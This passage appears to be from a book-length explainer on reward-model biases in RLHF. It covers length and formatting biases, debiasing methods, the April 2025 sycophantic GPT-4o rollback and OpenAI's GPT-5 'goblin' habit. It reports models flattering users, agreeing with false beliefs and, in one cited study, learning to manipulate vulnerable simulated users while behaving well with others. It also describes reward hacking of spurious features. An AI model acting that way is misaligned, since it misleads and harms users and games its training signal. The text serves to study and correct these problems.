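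Preference data alone can't show whether a reward model prefers length itself, because long answers in it usually differ from short ones in content too. An experiment could use three versions of each answer: a short one, the same answer padded to twice the length with restatements, and one of that same doubled length with relevant facts instead of padding. People would then use each version for a task, such as answering follow-up questions, to measure its quality independently of anyone's taste for long text. The score difference between the padded and short versions measures the reward model's preference for length, and the difference between the two long versions measures its preference for information. If the model scores the two long versions about equally, and both well above the short one, it is rewarding length.

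### Recent reward models

A simpler version of this experiment uses mathematics problems, where an answer's correctness is easy to check and doesn't depend on the length of the explanation. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran it on five reward models. Four were recent and scored at or near the top of RewardBench 2. The fifth, from 2023, uses DeBERTa, an older kind of network.

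A small Llama model attempted each problem in a grade-school set 100 times. The researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average) per problem. The same Llama model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version.

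Fein and colleagues also tested a correction that needs no retraining. They take the list of numbers φ that represents each response inside the reward model, average it over the long solutions and over the short ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove from every response whatever part of φ lies along p. Since the score is η·φ, where η holds the weights of the final layer, the corrected score is

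η·φ − (p·φ) × (η·p)

p·φ is the amount of verbosity in the response, and η·p is the reward the model adds per unit of verbosity. The formula subtracts their product from the reward. If η·p is 0.2, a long solution with p·φ = 6 loses 1.2 points and a short one with p·φ = 1 loses 0.2. If the reward model penalizes verbosity, η·p is negative and the formula adds points instead.

The middle columns of the table give the percentage of problems on which each reward model preferred the correct solution. The last column gives the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, before and after the correction.

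| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long, after correction | Length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 0.61 → 0.07 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 0.30 → 0.31 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 0.27 → 0.31 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 0.37 → 0.44 |

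The DeBERTa model preferred longer answers. It could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, and its 83.7% accuracy on long solutions came entirely from their length. After the correction for length, its accuracy fell back to near chance.

The four recent models had the opposite bias and often preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers going too far when they curated training data to remove the preference for length. Some of the penalty on long solutions may be deserved if the rewriting introduced mistakes, though the correction recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of the four models.

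Overshooting may not be the only cause. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary reward model on pairs of mathematics solutions, and it too gave markedly lower scores to longer ones. This could be partly because harder problems need longer solutions. Wrong solutions may also be wordier than right ones. They were slightly longer in Fein and colleagues' sample, and a reward model trained on such data would learn that short solutions tend to be correct.

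On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompt, the recent models' scores still rose with length, and the correction made the correlation slightly stronger. Fein and colleagues interpret this as undoing some of the overshoot. But a direction learned from mathematics could also be adding an unwanted preference for length on other prompts. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, because longer responses in the benchmark may be better. The correction reduced average accuracy on the benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

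In best-of-n selection with n = 64 on new mathematics problems, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the others changed by 0.2 points or less. So the correction removes a measurable bias from recent reward models but has not yet been shown to improve the mathematics answers they select.

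Length was one of several biases that Fein and colleagues found in all five models. The models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, and often gave higher scores to answers that agreed with a user's wrong answer. When a question listed several options, accuracy depended on where the correct one appeared. For one Skywork model, accuracy on mathematics differed by 24 points between the first and last positions. All five also gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Removing a single direction worked well for the uncertainty bias and partly for the position bias. It failed for agreement with the user because it also reduced agreement when the user was right.

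### Bold text, paragraphs and exclamation marks

Formatting can also sway a reward model. The benchmark RM-Bench includes easy pairs, in which the better answer has the richer style, and hard pairs, in which the worse answer does. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested three reward models on it. GRM, with 2 billion parameters, ranked 87% of the easy pairs correctly but only 46% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. FsfairX, with 7 billion, got 88% and 50%. The third model, with 70 billion, led the original RewardBench in late 2025 but ranked only 52% of the hard pairs correctly.

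They also split RewardBench pairs by individual features. FsfairX was right 93% of the time when the better response had more paragraph breaks and 76% when it had fewer. For exclamation marks, the figures were 91% and 71%. GRM showed a similar but smaller gap for exclamation marks and almost none for length. These comparisons are less controlled than the mathematics test, because pairs in which the plainer answer is better may be harder for other reasons. We can conclude little from the split for bold text, because the scores on one side were all exactly 66.67% or 100%, which suggests that side contained only a handful of pairs.

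Some of these preferences carried over to the trained policy. Shinoda and colleagues had each reward model choose the best and worst of five responses to about 60,000 prompts, then trained language models on the resulting pairs with DPO. With GRM's labels, Gemma-2-9B's answers grew 16% longer, and their average number of bold markers rose from 14.8 to 21.2. Exclamation marks became slightly more common with GRM's labels but fell by almost half with FsfairX's, even though FsfairX had the larger gap on the benchmark. When FsfairX labeled the policy's own responses, it chose the one with more exclamation marks only 52% of the time, so its bias on benchmark pairs was mostly absent from the training pairs.

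### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for length from the score. Shinoda and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, so a response that is 1,000 characters longer must score more than one point higher before the penalty to win. This raised FsfairX's accuracy from 78% to 85% on pairs in which the shorter response was better and lowered it from 95% to 93% on the rest. But a length penalty lowers the score as much for useful detail as for padding, and the right size is hard to find. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to PPO, the reward did not rise in two of their three settings.

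The length penalty's effect on the policy depends on how one measures quality. Llama-3-8B, trained on GRM's labels, won 47% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an LLM judge. With the length penalty, it won 40%. But when the win rate was adjusted statistically for length, the penalty raised it from 38% to 44%. Whether the penalty helped therefore depends on whether the longer answers were better or the judge was biased towards them.

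Shinoda and colleagues propose a more targeted method, which changes the reward model's internal activity while it is scoring:

1. Run the reward model on 500 benchmark examples and record the activity of every neuron at the last token.
2. For each neuron, compute the rank correlation between its activity and each of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt.
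3. Select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. A search on the same examples decides how many to take for each feature.
4. Whenever the model scores a new response, replace the activity of those neurons with their median values from step 1.

The selected neurons then react similarly to two responses that differ in length, while the other neurons still react to the differences between them. The method changed 1.7% of GRM's neurons and under 0.1% of FsfairX's, most of them in early layers.

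With GRM's labels, the neuron method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 47% to 50% and its length-adjusted win rate from 38% to 42%, so it avoided the trade-off. With FsfairX's labels, the win rates rose by one or two points, but chance is a plausible explanation. FsfairX's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was better rose by only 0.1 points, and it chose the longer response for training as often as before. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the length penalty helped both reward models far more than the neuron method did.

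Penalties and neuron selection both require someone to name the feature in advance. Yang and colleagues try to avoid this with a reward model that learns to split its own representation, φ. An encoder turns φ into two shorter lists of numbers, which they call causal and non-causal. Only the causal list feeds the final score, and a penalty on how much information it contains discourages the encoder from putting anything unnecessary there. A decoder has to rebuild φ from both lists, so whatever the causal list leaves out has to go into the non-causal one. An extra predictor learns to predict the human preference from the non-causal list, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

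One test created an artificial bias by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. The phrase was also added to a random 30% of all test responses. A standard reward model trained on the biased data was 11.4 points less accurate on the main test sets than one trained on clean data, while the factored model lost 1.7 points. In mathematics, the factored model's average score barely changed with response length. A policy trained with PPO on the factored model answered 74.0% of the main test problems correctly, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained on the standard reward model.

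It is not clear why the method works this well. The training objective does not distinguish causes of the preference from features that merely correlate with it. If length helps predict the labels, the extra predictor can use it too, so training should push length out of the non-causal list and toward the one that determines the score. The penalty on information may explain most of the method's success, by making the model keep only its strongest evidence. In that case the method could fail when the spurious feature is the strongest evidence, as length apparently was on WebGPT.

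### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues tested how penalizing length affects a policy's other behavior. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the score of a Skywork reward model minus λ for every 100 tokens, with λ at 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each setting. Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens and did not change accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answer, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. The runs without a penalty showed none of these changes.

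They call this reward bias substitution: the developer suppresses one spurious feature, and optimization moves the policy along another. A simplified version of an example in their proofs shows how it can happen. Suppose that length, expressed confidence and quality each vary across the starting policy's responses in a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and that the reward model scores a response as

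score = length + confidence + quality

Under the ideal policy described earlier, the average of each feature shifts by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Removing length from the score therefore changes the average of each other feature by −(its correlation with length)/β. Hedges take up words, so confident answers tend to be shorter. If the correlation between length and confidence is −0.3 and β is 2, removing length raises average confidence by 0.15 standard deviations. The reward for confidence itself is unchanged, but the preference for length had been lowering average confidence. With the same β, average quality falls by 0.25 standard deviations if longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, and rises by the same amount if the correlation is −0.5.

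These correlations occur in the starting policy's responses, so a benchmark of other responses may not reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting policies for which the same correction to the same reward model has four different outcomes, ranging from success to a loss of quality. Every test on the fixed benchmark gives identical results in all four cases, even if the testers know the true quality of each benchmark response. To distinguish the outcomes, a developer has to optimize against the reward model before and after the correction, then measure quality and the other suspected features in the resulting responses. If the benchmark consists of the starting policy's own responses, reweighting them by exp(score/β) can estimate the outcome without training.

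The GRPO experiment supports this account but doesn't prove every step. The rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, and shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model. Shinoda and colleagues' results may contain a second example. When they added the length penalty to GRM, the policy trained on its labels used 0.66 exclamation marks per answer instead of 0.50. The penalty had no such effect with FsfairX, and a few answers with many exclamation marks can shift averages this low.

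Tests of a published length correction give stronger evidence that benchmark results can mislead. The correction fits a smooth curve to scores as a function of length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*. Across all AlpacaEval responses pooled together, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the four recent reward models ended up preferring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On mathematics problems, all five ended up preferring longer answers, and one model's best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

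Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning. True quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, including two that Lamparth and colleagues re-tested. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't measure enough of the other features to rule out substitution. The rest didn't measure the policy's true quality.

Among other features, they recommend tracking sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy, because it is linked to length. They analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post, so a length penalty could favor sycophantic responses.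 But this link was found in text written by language models, and it does not show that length and sycophancy share a feature inside a reward model. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

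## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI explained what happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Both posts link the behavior to training on users' ratings.

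### The update and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and by OpenAI's account it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that ChatGPT saw potential in a cafe serving soggy cereal, which a user had suggested as a joke. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, also had the problem to some degree. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

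The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses a weighted sum of reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI is certain that it added this signal and that the resulting model was more sycophantic, but it is less certain that one caused the other. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and said that each change may have contributed. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding from inside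 the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI has not published a direct test, which would compare the same model trained with and without the new signal. The rollback doesn't show whether the signal was responsible, since it reversed all the changes at once.

A modest change in weights could be enough to make the combined reward favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, and the user-feedback signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the correction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

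Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and involve no users, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different groups of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the responses of one of several candidate versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate people. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It released HH because users had liked it, and later wrote that this was the wrong call.

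### Approval as a label for quality

A reward based on thumbs-up ratings treats each rating as a label for an answer's quality. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, these labels systematically overrate those answers.

More data doesn't remove this error, because it makes the estimate of approval more precise and approval is the wrong quantity. Suppose that 60% of raters approve of an honest answer about a bad business plan and 70% approve of a flattering one. With 100 ratings of each, the honest answer comes out ahead by chance about one time in fifteen. With a million ratings of each, the flattering answer is practically certain to come out ahead.

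Users often can't correct the error themselves, because someone who believes a false answer has no reason to rate it badly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs. In the rare conversations where users had visibly adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, most users kept believing it and expressed no regret. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with more potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than usual. These users chose to give ratings, though, so they may not represent users in general.

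### Earlier evidence from preference data

Researchers had found signs of this bias in human labels well before the incident. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 preference pairs from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these comparisons correctly predicted the human choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

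Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of what people preferred, though not always the best. People also tended to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But even a 56% preference corresponds to a score advantage of 0.24, which multiplies the odds of such a response by 11 under the ideal-policy formula given earlier, with β = 0.1.

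Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a similar reward model, while the correction contained no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

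Crowd-workers without internet access showed a similar pattern. They usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging responses to someone else's belief, whereas ChatGPT users often rate responses to their own, which could make the bias stronger.

Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model, for n up to 32, made the selected answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise a text more when the user said they liked it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't be the only cause.

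A later study suggests that the bias in human labels depends heavily on who does the labeling and what the user has said. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much responses in three preference datasets agreed with users' claims. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user's claim, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

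| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the gap was about 14 points for valid factual claims, where agreeing is the right response. A reward model trained on such data could still learn to reward agreement in general, much as the Waterbirds network learned to rely on the background. The 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena is more worrying. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena has the labels most like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since users vote on answers to their own prompts.

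### When optimization increases sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues had shown that preference data can favor agreement, but not when training would amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition for the ideal policy (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(score/β) over the agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over the corrective ones. After training, the share of agreeing responses is

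p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

This is larger than p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The change is small if p is close to 0 or 1, so a model that almost never agrees with a particular false belief is fairly safe from this effect.

When β is large, optimization is weak, and training increases sycophancy if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrective ones. When β is small, the highest scores in each group matter most, and the result can reverse.

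Suppose that half of the starting model's responses agree with the user. Every corrective response scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 4. Agreeing responses therefore average 0.4, and a developer who checked only the average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy. At β = 10 it does so slightly, lowering the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 49%. But at β = 0.5, m₁ is 299 and m₀ is 7.4, so the share rises to 98%, and almost all of the agreeing responses are the charming ones.

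Best-of-n works similarly. It weights each response by the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher, raised to the power n − 1. Larger values of n therefore favor whichever group has more of the top-scoring responses.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the difference in average scores back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a corrective one matter here. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average score of the agreeing responses minus that of the corrective ones equals the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, averaged over all such pairs.

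The share of comparisons that agreeing responses win doesn't determine the average gap between their scores and those of corrective responses. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each beat a corrective response 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons. But their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrective responses slightly higher on average.

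This derivation assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model that can fit any pattern, so the bias doesn't come from too few labels or too small a network.

### Measuring the reward gap

To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from the test set that Sharma and colleagues released. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all the responses.

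On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. So the reward models favored correction on most prompts, but on many others, training would likely push a policy toward the user's mistake.

The two sets of responses may also have differed in style, since one set of instructions asked for support and the other for correction. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth, so part of the gap may come from a preference for an encouraging tone. The prompts are also imperfect. In one example, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, and it is hard to say what a correction would be. The reward models are small by current standards, so the share could be quite different for the ones that large developers use.

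They next checked whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, then ran best-of-n on responses from a different language model that had received no special instructions. As n grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on the positive-gap prompts and less sycophantic on the negative-gap prompts. This supports the theory's account of optimization, because the gap predicted the change even in another model's responses. The experiment never varied the labels, so it doesn't test the theory's account of them. After PPO training, the second model was also more sycophantic than before.

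Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. The second cause should be strongest when users rate answers to their own prompts, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

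### Correcting the reward

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a prompt is

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example with the charming responses, λ at β = 0.5 is 0.5 × log(299 / 7.4), or about 1.85, and the share of agreeing responses stays at 50%. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is the closest, measured by KL, to the policy that uncorrected training would produce. Within each group, the penalty leaves the relative probabilities of responses unchanged, so training can still favor clear corrections over confusing ones.

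Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of compute, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that works on average. They did not train a policy with either version, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection. The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that is already sycophantic before training stays that way.

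Detecting the responses to penalize is the hard part. The developer needs one classifier to recognize a false belief in the prompt and another to recognize when the response agrees with it, even implicitly. Both will make mistakes, and a policy trained against them may learn to express agreement in ways they miss.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or supervision by models, but these replacements can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO on scores from LLM judges. When the judges' instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions downplayed those values. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values moved the rate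 in both directions.

### Why the A/B test missed the problem

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how much people use the product. The update added the thumbs ratings to training, and side-by-side preferences are also a form of user approval. If flattery raises approval, training on approval produces more flattery, and the A/B test then counts the higher approval as an improvement.

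Meta has published an experiment that shows this happening with a different button. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give a response a heart emoji, which happens for about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in A/B tests, but the model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

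They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, giving the new reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. Scores from the helpfulness reward model, which Meta had trained on annotators' judgments, fell by 4% and 16%. The chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye more often, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data. The share of responses with the word rose from 0.7% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one, where the chatbot sometimes repeated it turn after turn. The A/B test alone would have favored the higher weight, but Han and colleagues noticed the drawbacks because they had a separate measure of helpfulness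 and read the conversations.

A test for sycophancy likewise needs a standard that doesn't depend on the user's approval. Sharma and colleagues had published such a test in 2023. In it, a model comments on an argument that the user claims either to like or to dislike. The argument is the same both times, so any difference in praise comes from the user's opinion. All five assistants they tested, including two from OpenAI, adjusted their feedback to match that opinion.

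Ordinary safety tests are a poor substitute for sycophancy tests because they mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had an LLM judge score 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models. The judge's refuse-or-comply verdicts explained only 29% of the variation in its own sycophancy scores.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to block launches over concerns about behavior even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This last change may not remove the bias. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those with the sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its responses higher and said they were more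 likely to return, but were less willing to repair the conflict. HH had also done well on daily return. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it still pays attention to whether people come back, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Averages over all users can also hide serious harm to a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

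OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still choosing it every day, and Fortune (2026) reported that some were protesting.

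## The goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

A year after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI traced another unwanted habit in its models to their rewards, this time to one particular reward signal. The models had begun mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, often where they didn't belong. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 29, 2026) describes the investigation. The habit was mostly harmless, but it is useful to study because the words are easy to count.

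### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look alarming at the time.

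GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, which users noticed too, and OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", added a system prompt that asked for a playful, nerdy mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, the ratio between Nerdy and everything else was

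(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response elsewhere.

OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and the percentages are consistent with goblins being either rare or common. If other responses contained one goblin per 10,000, Nerdy responses contained 78 per 10,000, and a typical Nerdy user would seldom see one. If other responses contained one per 100, Nerdy responses averaged 0.78 each, and a typical Nerdy user would see them often. The 175% rise is hard to interpret for the same reason.

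The goblins were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, so a general internet fashion is an unlikely explanation, since it should have affected all personalities more evenly. But the concentration doesn't show that a reward was responsible, because the Nerdy prompt itself invites whimsical metaphors, and people who choose Nerdy may ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The total should have fallen by about two thirds if Nerdy's former users then got goblins at the ordinary rate. Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, even though it launched without a Nerdy option. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the goblins immediately.

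The public learned of the problem when OpenAI posted a file on GitHub that included its instructions for suppressing the behavior. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that these instructions, which were for coding, twice told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* describes chat logs from a Google employee whose GPT-5.5 agent wrote "goblin" several times in one day, apparently in place of a word like "thingy".

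Outsiders who looked for the habit got mixed results. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Arena, which runs a public site for comparing models, confirmed the habit in its own traffic. The post also tested five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, on a few short prompts, running each prompt ten times per model. Asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. Asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, these three models never mentioned goblins. The post takes this as evidence against a cause in reinforcement learning. But ten tries are too few to reliably detect a rare habit. If 2% of responses mention a goblin, ten responses will contain none 82% of the time. One-word answers also can't contain the metaphors in which OpenAI saw the creatures.

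The habit may also be older than GPT-5.1, as OpenAI acknowledges. The linguistics blog Ace Linguist (2026) reports goblins and gremlins in its author's chats as far back as GPT-4o, and notes that Tumblr users often call themselves goblins. Earlier use of the words is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because the model had to write them occasionally before a reward could make them common.

### The audit of reward signals

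To find out whether a reward was involved, OpenAI used Codex to compare outputs from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. It then checked which ones each reward signal scored higher. Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that goblins just come up in tasks that earn high rewards. GRPO similarly compares answers to the same question.

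The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score outputs with creature words higher than outputs without them.

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, not the rate at which outputs with a goblin beat outputs without one. A dataset counts as positive regardless of how large the average advantage is or how many goblins the dataset contains. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but chance is an unlikely explanation. It takes at least 21 datasets to produce 76.2% (16 of 21), and 21 coin flips give 16 or more heads only 1.3% of the time.

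The most important missing number is the size of the advantage, which could be 0.1 or 0.5 and still be positive in 76.2% of datasets. Under the ideal-policy formula with β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a goblin by 2.7, which happens to be about the size of the rise after GPT-5.1. An advantage of 0.5 multiplies them by 148.

The audit also does not fully establish that the creature words were a spurious feature. It holds the task fixed but not the rest of the answer, and answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. The reward was meant to favor playful answers, so part of their advantage may have been warranted. A stricter test would change only the metaphor, such as "a little goblin in your code" to "a little saboteur in your code", and score both versions. OpenAI does not report doing this. The other reward signals provide a partial check, because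 they should also have favored answers with goblins if those answers were better in general. OpenAI says that the Nerdy reward stood out but gives no figures for the others.

### How the habit spread to other prompts

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. This explains the goblins in the 2.5% of responses that used the Nerdy personality, but a third of all goblin mentions came from the other 97.5%.

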